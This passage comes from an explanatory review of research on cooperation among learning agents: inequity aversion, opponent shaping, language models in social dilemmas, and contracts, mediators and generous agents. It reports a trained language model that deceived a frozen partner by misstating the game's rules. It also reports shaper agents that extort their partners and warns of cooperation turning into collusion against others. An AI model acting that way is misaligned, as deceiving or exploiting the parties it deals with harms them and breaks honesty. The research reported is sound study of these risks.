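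Thirty students of computing, games and digital media played a simple shooting game alongside these agents. In each round, the agent decided how much shield energy to share with the student. The students then rated how believable the agent was as a character, on a scale of 1 to 5. The equaliser averaged 4.5, the total-maximiser 4.19 and the selfish agent 3.84. Surprisingly, the selfish agent seemed the least believable even though its type was the most common among real people. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides conclude that players judge agents by how they imagine people behave. But the students received the energy themselves, so their ratings may partly reflect how well each agent had treated them.

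### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Cooperating in a matrix game is a single choice, whereas players in a sequential social dilemma have to learn how to cooperate over hundreds of small moves in a simulated world, where the harm from selfishness appears late. In the two games of this kind that have become standard, an apple is worth 1 point to whoever eats it, and agents can fire a beam that deducts 50 points from another player and 1 point from themselves.

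Clean Up is a public goods game. Apples grow in an orchard, but only if a nearby river is clean enough, and waste keeps flowing into the river. An agent that leaves the orchard to clean gets no reward for cleaning, while everyone else can eat the apples that result. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so there is nothing to eat unless at least one agent cleans.

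Commons Harvest requires restraint because an eaten apple grows back faster when more apples are left around it. With three or more nearby, it has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. With one nearby, the average is 200 steps, and with none, the apple never grows back. An agent that eats the last apple of a patch gains 1 point and destroys the patch for everyone.

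Applying inequity aversion to these games raises a problem of timing. Players eat at different moments, so a comparison of their rewards at a single step says little about who is doing better. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running sums. At each step, a player's sum is

eₜ = γλ × eₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γλ is a number below 1 that makes old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, for example, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts for 0.35. This also explains how a small penalty can have a large effect. One apple adds 1 to the sum, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, 10 in all. For an agent ahead of everyone else, a guilt weight of 0.05 then costs about half an apple for each apple eaten.

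Hughes and colleagues trained agents in groups of five. Selfish learners did badly in both games. With the guilt penalty, two of the five agents in Clean Up consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group ate well. An agent could reduce its guilt penalty fastest by cleaning, because that let the others catch up. The envy penalty did not help in this game.

In Commons Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly, while envy improved them a lot, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent policed the others by fining them. With an envy weight of 5, an agent that is 10 points behind one of its four companions loses 12.5 points of reward at every step, so it is well worth giving up 1 point to fine that companion. The fines discouraged overeating and the apples lasted longer, but the group lost a huge number of points to fines.

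The benefit of the social term disappeared when the researchers delayed it, so part of its value came from penalising overeating or idling at once instead of hundreds of steps later. Like benevolent agents in the prisoner's dilemma, the guilty agents were "quite exploitable", as Hughes and colleagues put it, since cooperation in Clean Up required nearly all agents to have the guilt penalty.

### Mixed populations

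Two years later, McKee and colleagues asked whether agents in a population should all have the same social preference. They trained populations of 30, drawing five agents at a time to play Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches of apples. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target angle, either 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the angles varied around a mean, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. An equality score of 1 means all the agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

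| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | Equality | Clean Up: total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists at 90° were productive but very unequal. Each agent aimed for the others to have everything, which all five could not achieve at once. Most ended up working for the group while a few specialised in eating. The mixed populations around 75° avoided this split. In Clean Up, they produced more than three times as much as the altruists and shared it far more evenly. Within the two 75° populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher angles cleaned more and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch.

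McKee and colleagues credit diversity for these results, but their design does not isolate its effect. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the altruists in average angle as well as variety. An agent with a target of 75° can still eat, because it meets the target when the others average 3.7 times its own reward. The two kinds of population share only one mean, 45°, where their totals hardly differ, given how much they varied between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with a slightly higher median reward in HarvestPatch when the mean angle was high, but the corresponding effect in Clean Up was not significant.

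### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combine benevolence, which raises output regardless of who receives it, with inequity aversion, which evens out rewards but doesn't necessarily raise them. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* does this by using the constant-elasticity formula as a learner's objective. It applies the formula to each player's rewards from the current step onwards rather than to running sums of past rewards, so an agent that cleans now gets credit for the apples that others eat later. The paper has a 2022 conference header but appeared online in July 2026.

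The main test was Clean Up with two agents and a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Wei and colleagues set the weight on the agent's own reward to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten with inequity aversion. This never happened with selfish agents or with agents rewarded for the group's average, where one agent always did the cleaning. Together, the two agents with the combined preference earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for the group-average reward, 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for selfishness. Their equality score was 0.77, compared with 0.06 for the group-average reward.

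The two parameters had different effects. More weight on the other agent's reward led to more cleaning, up to a point where equality collapsed. With a lower ρ, the agents divided the rewards and the cleaning more evenly but did about the same amount of cleaning in total. In Commons Harvest, the altruistic part accounted for most of the effect, because rewards were nearly equal under every method.

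These settings are far from human ones. An agent with a weight of 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 would give away about 74% of the money under the formula for dictator gifts. The evidence is also narrow, since most of it comes from pairs of agents. Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free riders.

### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

All of these learners receive the other players' rewards as numbers. A simulation can easily supply them, but two companies, for instance, have no reason to let their self-driving cars report rewards to each other. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) proposes a way to do without this information. Each agent trains a small model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what happened next. It then applies this model to what another agent saw and did, to estimate what it would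 have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in the usual social term. The agents still need access to each other's observations and actions during training.

The researchers tried using the estimates in the reward itself, sometimes with a look-ahead that adds the future rewards the agent would expect in the other's position. They also tried using them in the learning step to change how strongly each action is reinforced. The results below are averages over eight training runs, with five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest.

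| Social preference | Clean Up: total | Poorest agent | Commons Harvest: total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the learning step | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

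With benevolence and true rewards, the total in Clean Up rose sixfold, but the poorest agent got nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it. In Commons Harvest, the total tripled, but the poorest agent fell from 28 points to less than 1, and nearly all the extra apples went to one agent. The benevolence formula allows this because an agent that cleans and never eats still gets high utility from the apples that others eat.

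Inequity aversion with estimates did much better in Clean Up. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the total was only 12% below the highest in the table. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that true rewards are misleading here, because an agent that has just eaten seems much better off than a cleaner for whom apples are about to grow. The look-ahead corrects for that, but the true-reward learner in this comparison had no look-ahead, so the improvement does not show that estimates are better than true rewards.

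The results in Commons Harvest are harder to interpret. Inequity aversion with true rewards produced large negative totals because agents fined each other, and these totals varied greatly between runs. They also contrast with the earlier success of envy in this game. Control agents that ignored each other and only rescaled their own rewards reached a total of 302. The poorest of them got 31 points, more than the poorest agent got under any social preference. A decent result for the worst-off agent in this game is therefore not evidence of concern for others.

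In a third game, Escape Room, the burden is explicitly unequal. Three of five agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever, which opens a door that gives 10 points to each agent standing at it. Selfish learners never learned to pull the lever. Several of the social learners reached the best possible total of 17, but the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then added a record of every agent's estimated earnings across episodes and used it to reduce the reward of agents that had been ahead. This spread the losses among the agents, but the total fell to about a quarter of the optimum because the agents had no signal of whose turn it was.

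Inequity aversion with the look-ahead collapsed when agents could see only the part of the map around them, while benevolence in the learning step kept working. In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued each apple at 2 points instead of 1. An agent cannot detect this difference using a model of its own reward, which estimates only what the agent itself would have earned. The self-referenced learners still left their poorest agent better off than the true-reward learners did. But under every method, including those with access to the true rewards, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and got roughly twice the return.

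## Learning with the partner's learning in view

An agent that receives reward for its partner's points will keep cooperating with a partner who exploits it. Opponent shaping rewards the agent only for its own points and changes how it learns. The agent takes into account that its partner is also learning, and that its own behaviour affects what the partner learns.

### Why selfish learners end up defecting

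Two reinforcement learners that each maximise their own reward in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could both learn tit for tat and earn 3 points a round. In practice, they nearly always learn to defect. Each one works out which of its actions earn more against the partner's current behaviour and treats that behaviour as fixed.

Suppose the partner currently cooperates half the time. Cooperating then lowers the agent's score in this round by an average of 1.5 points (2 if the partner cooperates and 1 if it defects). The agent can recover the loss only if the partner responds. In the next round, the agent scores at most 4 points more if the partner cooperates than if it defects, so an agent that looks one round ahead gains from cooperating only if this makes the partner at least 37.5 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A partner that starts with random settings hardly responds, so the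 agent learns to defect, and the partner does too, for the same reason.

Once both agents always defect, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so they are at an equilibrium. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most games of reasonable complexity have infinitely many such equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. Learning can therefore lead two agents to an equilibrium that is bad for both.

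### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings of the agent and its partner, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards that each can expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step that it expects the partner to take next. This adds a term to its update:

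δη × (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here δ and η are the step sizes of the two learners, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains or loses when the partner's settings change. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's settings would redirect the partner's learning.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains when the partner cooperates more. If the agent responds more strongly to the partner's moves, cooperation becomes more profitable for the partner, so the partner's next learning step makes it more likely to cooperate. The extra term therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity, even when reciprocity earns nothing against the partner's current strategy.

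Foerster and colleagues tested this with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit for tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner earned −1.28 and its partner −1.54, both better than two ordinary learners did. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, so a player gained by switching to LOLA whichever type of partner it had.

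These agents could read their partner's settings directly. The researchers also tested a version that estimates the settings from the partner's behaviour. They used the Coin Game, in which an agent gets a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is that player's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read their partner's settings, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

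LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent assumes it can shape the other without adapting in turn.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect. Their method works with advantages. The advantage of an action is the reward that follows it minus the reward that the agent would expect on average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round t with

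A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγ × (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ) × Bₜ,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k.

- Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in the current round, as in ordinary training.
- The sum adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds. Because γ is below 1, older rounds count for less. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected.
- Bₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round. It is positive if the current moves are good for the partner.
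- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and β be 0.5. Suppose cooperating now gives the agent an advantage of −1 and the partner +2, and defecting gives the agent +1 and the partner −2. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the two previous rounds, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and multiplying by βγ gives 0.77. If it was −1 in both rounds, the result is −0.77.

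| | Ordinary training | After two good rounds | After two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 | −1 + 0.77 × 2 = 0.54 | −1 − 0.77 × 2 = −2.54 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 1 − 0.77 × 2 = −0.54 | 1 + 0.77 × 2 = 2.54 |

Ordinary training discourages cooperation whether the agent has been doing well or badly. Advantage Alignment encourages cooperation when the agent has been doing well, and discourages it more strongly than ordinary training does when the agent has been doing badly.

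The formula follows from assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own reward and chooses an action more often the more reward it expects to follow. That reward depends partly on the agent's next moves. If the partner has just helped the agent, the agent can make the partner more likely to do so again by helping it in return. This is why the formula multiplies the agent's past gains by the partner's present ones.

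Duque and colleagues proved that the added term is zero at any equilibrium, including mutual defection. The method can steer two learners away from mutual defection before they reach it, but the added term has no effect on a pair that has already settled there.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned something close to tit for tat. Replacing Bₜ with the sum of all the other players' advantages extends the method to larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies this version to investment decisions. Because the formula does not identify which player caused the agent's past losses, one free rider can make the agent less helpful to everyone. Conditional cooperators hurt each other in a similar way when they can respond only by withholding contributions.

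Duque and colleagues tested the group version in a seven-player Commons Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0, their agent scored 1.63 and no other method scored above 0.94. However, this agent was the best of ten training runs, so the average run may have done worse.

### Three dilemmas for language models

Unlike these small networks, language models have already learned a great deal about human norms before they play. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* whether that knowledge protects the models from learning to defect. They trained models on three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

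One game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This game probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompts did not name it and labeled the two actions A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each player values each type of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both players can see all the values. They state at the same time how many of each item they want. If their requests for an item add up to more than ten, each gets a share in proportion to their request, so players who both ask for all ten hats get five each. The pair does best when each item goes to whoever values it more.

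Trust-and-Split, which Piche and colleagues designed, adds conversation and private information. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players each send one message and then state how many coins they want. The hands and requests are revealed before the next round, so a player can detect a lie and respond to it. If the players are honest and the one with the winning hand takes every coin, they average 50 points each over many rounds. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, and average 27.5.

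Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own points. Every model ended up at the greedy payoff in every game, losing whatever cooperative habits it had at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling to the greedy payoff, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight there. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

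Training against a fixed partner produced deception. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights were frozen. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes misstated the rules, claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had a similar outcome after about 150 steps. Both partners were set to low reasoning effort and could not learn between games, so the result may not carry over to models that think longer.

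### Cooperation without being exploited

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights. Advantage Alignment only changes the number that multiplies each action's update, so Piche and colleagues could use it on the Qwen model. They estimated each advantage by running several games with the same random events and comparing the agent's result in one game with its average in the others. In about half of the training games, the partner was an older version of the agent.

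The table compares the resulting agents with unconditional cooperators and defectors. In Split No-Comm, these followed fixed rules, and 127.5 is the average that two cooperators would earn under the game's rules. In Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained the cooperators to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, which is the same as benevolence with w = 1, and the defectors to maximise their own reward.

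| Players | Split No-Comm: points per round | Trust-and-Split: points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

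Agents trained on the sum of rewards do best when they play each other, but playing with a defector cuts their earnings to about a third. Advantage Alignment agents lose little to defectors, but when they play each other they earn somewhat less than agents trained on the sum of rewards. Part of that shortfall comes from two failed training runs out of eight in Trust-and-Split, which ended in greedy play. The other six must have averaged about 46 points.

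On these averages, a summed-reward agent in Trust-and-Split scores higher than an Advantage Alignment agent until about half of its partners are defectors, assuming each agent's other partners are of its own kind. But a partner facing a summed-reward agent has no selfish reason to cooperate, since it gets 50.6 points by defecting and 49.9 by cooperating. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a partner does better by cooperating, with 37.1 points rather than 30.0.

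Piche and colleagues checked this by training a new selfish learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. Unlike the learner that faced GPT-OSS-120B, this one found no way to exploit its partner and learned to cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 points when playing each other. Against an opponent that always defected, they lost the first round by cooperating and then defected. Instructing an untrained model to play tit for tat also worked reasonably well in this game but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two.

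The agents share less with partners that never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, they scored 134.0 points against unconditional cooperators, who scored 102.7. A selfish agent loses nothing by taking more than its share from a partner that never punishes it.

The method is also fragile. With the settings used for Qwen, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text after about 400 steps. If β is too large, agents can learn to do badly on purpose, because multiplying a negative sum of past advantages by a negative advantage for the partner gives a positive result. Training also requires the partner's rewards, though the finished agent can play without them. The evidence comes from three two-player games, and each agent played only the game it had trained on, so the results do not show that agents would reciprocate in an unfamiliar game.

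### Shaping can also exploit

Opponent shaping need not benefit the partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward across them. It also saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its moves changed the partner's behaviour over several updates.

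Two ordinary learners playing each other ended up earning 1 point each a round. A shaper earned 3.96 points a round and left its partner with 0.10, although the partner could have secured at least 1 point by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often while the partner kept cooperating, and finally defected almost all the time.

The same method produced cooperation when the shaper's rewards favored it. In a stag hunt, where both players score highest by cooperating but each is safer acting alone, 90% of ordinary pairs settled on the worse outcome, while every pair with a shaper reached the better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in every run after the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points failed, because the shaper cooperated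 while its partner defected. These experiments used one small model that could answer only with a single symbol, so they do not show how shaping would work between models that can talk.

Although this method can exploit a partner in this way, it leads to tit for tat when both players use it. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a shaper does best against an ordinary learner by extorting it, but when two shapers try to extort each other, each rewards the other for cooperating more, so both become more cooperative.

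In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen without a special learning rule. They trained small sequence models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, and the models chose each move based on the whole history of the match. Half of the matches were against another learner and half were against a simple rule with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The models did not know which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out and adapt during the match. A partner can shape that adaptation just as it can shape learning between matches.

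The learners learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended in mutual defection when they trained only with other learners or when the researchers told them who the partner was. Weis and colleagues also tested each step of the explanation separately. An agent trained only against the simple rules learned to adapt within a match, and a new agent learned to extort it. Two such extorters became cooperative when trained against each other. Language models also adapt to what they read during a conversation, so training them with varied partners might have the same effect, but this experiment did not include language models.

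### Why a reciprocator would keep the money

All of these agents cooperate because cooperating changes what their partner does later. In a one-shot dictator game, the recipient does nothing, so the agent has no later behaviour to influence. LOLA's added term contains the effect of the partner's settings on the agent's reward, which is zero when the partner has no move. Advantage Alignment's added term contains a sum over earlier rounds, and a one-shot game has none. Both methods therefore reduce to ordinary selfish learning, which favours keeping everything. Training on the sum of rewards would not favour giving either, since at w = 1 the agent is indifferent to who gets the money.

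A language model trained to reciprocate might still give something in a dictator game if habits from its earlier training survived. Piche and colleagues did not test their agents in this game, so it is unknown whether training for reciprocity preserves, strengthens or weakens those habits.

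## Gifts, punishment, contracts and generous examples among agents

A designer can make an agent cooperate by choosing a reward or learning rule that trains it to be benevolent or to reciprocate. When many companies and users each send out their own agents, no single designer can do this for all of them. Other methods leave an agent's aims alone and instead change what it gains from its actions, what others know about it, or whom it plays with.

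### Sharing rewards by agreement

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied agreements in which players commit, before a game starts, to hand each other a fixed share of whatever they earn. Each player keeps a share s of its own points and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 players, so it ends up with

s × own points + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' points.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the smallest share that works is 40%. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and keeps 2s of them. The partner loses 3 points, and the defector would have received 3(1 − s) of those. The two amounts are equal at s = 0.6, so cooperating earns more once each player hands over more than 40%. Against a defector, cooperating costs the player 1 point and brings the partner 4, so 20% would already be enough. At exactly 40%, the payoffs are these:

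| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player who keeps 60% of its own points and receives 40% of its partner's gives the partner's points 2/3 of the weight of its own, which is also the threshold for a benevolent agent. But this agreement actually transfers points. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 2 points under the agreement, while a benevolent agent without it gets none. When both players cooperate, each gives the other 1.2 points, so neither loses any points through the agreement.

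The agreement needs enforcement. Once both players have cooperated, a player who keeps its own 1.2 points and still receives its partner's ends up with 4.2 and leaves the partner with 1.8. Willis and colleagues suggest enforcing the agreement with legal contracts or with programs that transfer the points automatically. If the agreement lapses, defecting is again the better choice in the next game. Playing a fixed number of rounds doesn't reduce the required share, because of backward induction.

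Larger groups usually have to share more. In the public goods game from Zurich, each token costs its contributor 0.6 and brings the other three players 1.2 in total, so by the same formula each player would have to hand over 60%. Willis and colleagues analysed a dilemma in which defecting gains a player 1 point and cooperating gives the others 3 points to split. The necessary share there rises from 25% with two players to 75% with ten. But if each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, that neighbour needs to hand over only 25%, whatever the size of the group.

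### Gifts, outside payments and fines

A player can also give rewards to another without any mutual agreement. Willis and colleagues review experiments in which learning agents had an extra action for gifting points, and others in which an agent learned to choose gifts that would shape what the recipients learned. A gift reduces the giver's own reward, so a selfish giver gains only if the gift changes what the recipient does.

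Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma commits to giving the partner 1.5 points for cooperating. The partner now earns 1.5 points by cooperating with a defector, which is better than the 1 point from mutual defection. The giver's best move is still to defect, which leaves it with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 points. Both players do better than in mutual defection, but together they earn 5 points instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated. The partner also has no reason to keep cooperating once the gifts stop.

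In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, an outside agent watches a group of learners and gives them extra rewards and punishments. It learns which to give by anticipating how each learner will update its parameters, much as a LOLA agent does with its partner. In simple matrix games, learners that would otherwise have defected came to cooperate.

Such a planner needs a budget to reward cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would have to pay each cooperator slightly more than 2 points to make cooperation the better choice. If both players cooperate, it pays over 4 points a round, which is more than the pair gains by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If it instead fined defectors the same amount, no one would pay once both players cooperated. If the planner leaves and the agents keep learning, they have the same reason to defect as before. In a stag hunt, agents that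 had learned to cooperate would have no such reason, because neither player gains by defecting while the other cooperates.

Agents can also fine each other, but the punisher gives up some of its own reward while the whole group benefits. A selfish agent would rather leave the job to someone else, which makes it a second-order free rider, one that cooperates but does not help to punish those who don't. Fines therefore deter free riding only while some agent is willing to impose them at its own expense. The agents that fined greedy neighbours in Commons Harvest did so because Hughes and colleagues had added an envy penalty to their reward. Willis and colleagues note that selfish agents may also punish cooperators to keep them from succeeding.

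### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested language models under four kinds of arrangement:

- Repetition. The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation. Players get a new partner every round and see that partner's recent moves. In a fuller version, they also see what the partner's earlier partners had done.
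- Mediation. A player may let a mediator choose its move, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
- Contracts. Players agree on payments between them that depend on their actions.

A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. If the partner doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting. So a selfish player never loses by delegating, and neither player has to give the other any points. A good contract makes a defector give a cooperator more than 2 points. As long as both cooperate, this remains a threat and neither player gives up any points.

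The models had to design these mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. A contract also needed every player's acceptance. That requirement matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, earlier theory had shown that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game with simultaneous moves, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers set prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The models played every possible match-up three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in all.

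In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, in which higher-scoring models made up a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this result for reputation.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
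| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's moves only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an arrangement, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games, and selection drove it out. With an arrangement, selection favored models that cooperated, because they earned more than those that exploited others or misunderstood the rules. Mediation did worse than contracts in the equal mix because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

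But contracts divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under them, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that defected. They also warn that cooperation between players can be collusion against everyone else. In their traveller's dilemma, for example, the two sellers "cooperate" by keeping prices high.

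The weak results for reputation are surprising. Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, although universal defection remains one too. But when partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. Extra information about earlier partners made the results slightly worse, although in theory it helps players tell a free rider from someone who was punishing one. Cooperation also rose when further rounds were less likely, although a player concerned about its future reputation should cooperate less in that case.

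Claude agents did sustain giving through reputation in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, but all the agents ran on the same model, an earlier version of Claude. CoopEval ran each match-up only three times, so its averages are more reliable than its results for any particular pair. The prompts also asked for selfish play, so the score of 0.07 does not show how the models behave without that instruction.

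### Adding agents that always give

Another approach is to keep the rules and place agents that always contribute in the group. This gives a selfish player no new reason to contribute, since a player who contributes a token loses the same amount however much the others give.

Conditional cooperators should respond, however. In the earlier example, one free rider played with three people who started at 10 tokens and then matched the average of the others. If an agent that always gives 20 tokens replaces one of the three, the remaining two each see contributions of 20, 10 and 0. These average 10, so the two keep giving 10 indefinitely instead of giving less each round. With a return of 0.4, the generous agent earns 16 tokens a round, less than the 20 it would have if nobody contributed, while the free rider earns 36.

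*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulated the selfish case. Each of its 1,024 "humans" was a simulated player represented by a single number, its probability of cooperating. Players with higher scores left more offspring, and mutation occasionally replaced a number with a random one. Each player took its turn at the centre of a group of five, whose members could each contribute 1 unit to a pool that was multiplied by r. A contributor gets back r/5 of its own unit, so it loses by contributing unless r is at least 5.

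AI agents then replaced a fraction ρ of each player's four neighbours. Hintze and Adami compared three policies for them over 10,000 generations.

Under the first policy, the agents always cooperated. The players still did not start cooperating until r reached about 5, because they received the agents' contributions whatever they did themselves. Under the second policy, each player had another evolving number that set how often the agents around it cooperated. Players evolved to make the agents cooperate, at no loss to themselves, and kept their own unit. The threshold again stayed at about 5.

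The third policy made the agents copy the central player. A player who contributes now brings in its own unit and one more from each of its mimics, about 4ρ of them, but pays for only one. Its return is r(1 + 4ρ)/5, so contributing pays when

r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

If a quarter of the neighbours are mimics, the threshold multiplier falls from 5 to 2.5, and if half are, it falls to about 1.7. If all are, any multiplier above 1 is enough and the dilemma disappears. Mimicking was the only policy that made the neighbours' contributions depend on the player's.

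In the model, the mimics know the player's exact probability of cooperating and copy it in the same round, which Hintze and Adami acknowledge is an idealisation. The simulation scores only the central player, so it ignores what the agents' owners lose when the agents contribute, and an agent never has to choose which of several players to copy. Michigan State University's *Study asks*, a news item about the work, refers to "human players" without explaining that they are simulated. It also claims that the second policy made matters worse, but in the paper the players' threshold did not change.

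More mimics always help in this model, but that may not be true in other models. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis) placed programmed agents at random in a mathematical model of a social network and found that an intermediate number of them promoted cooperation best.

### Generous examples for language models

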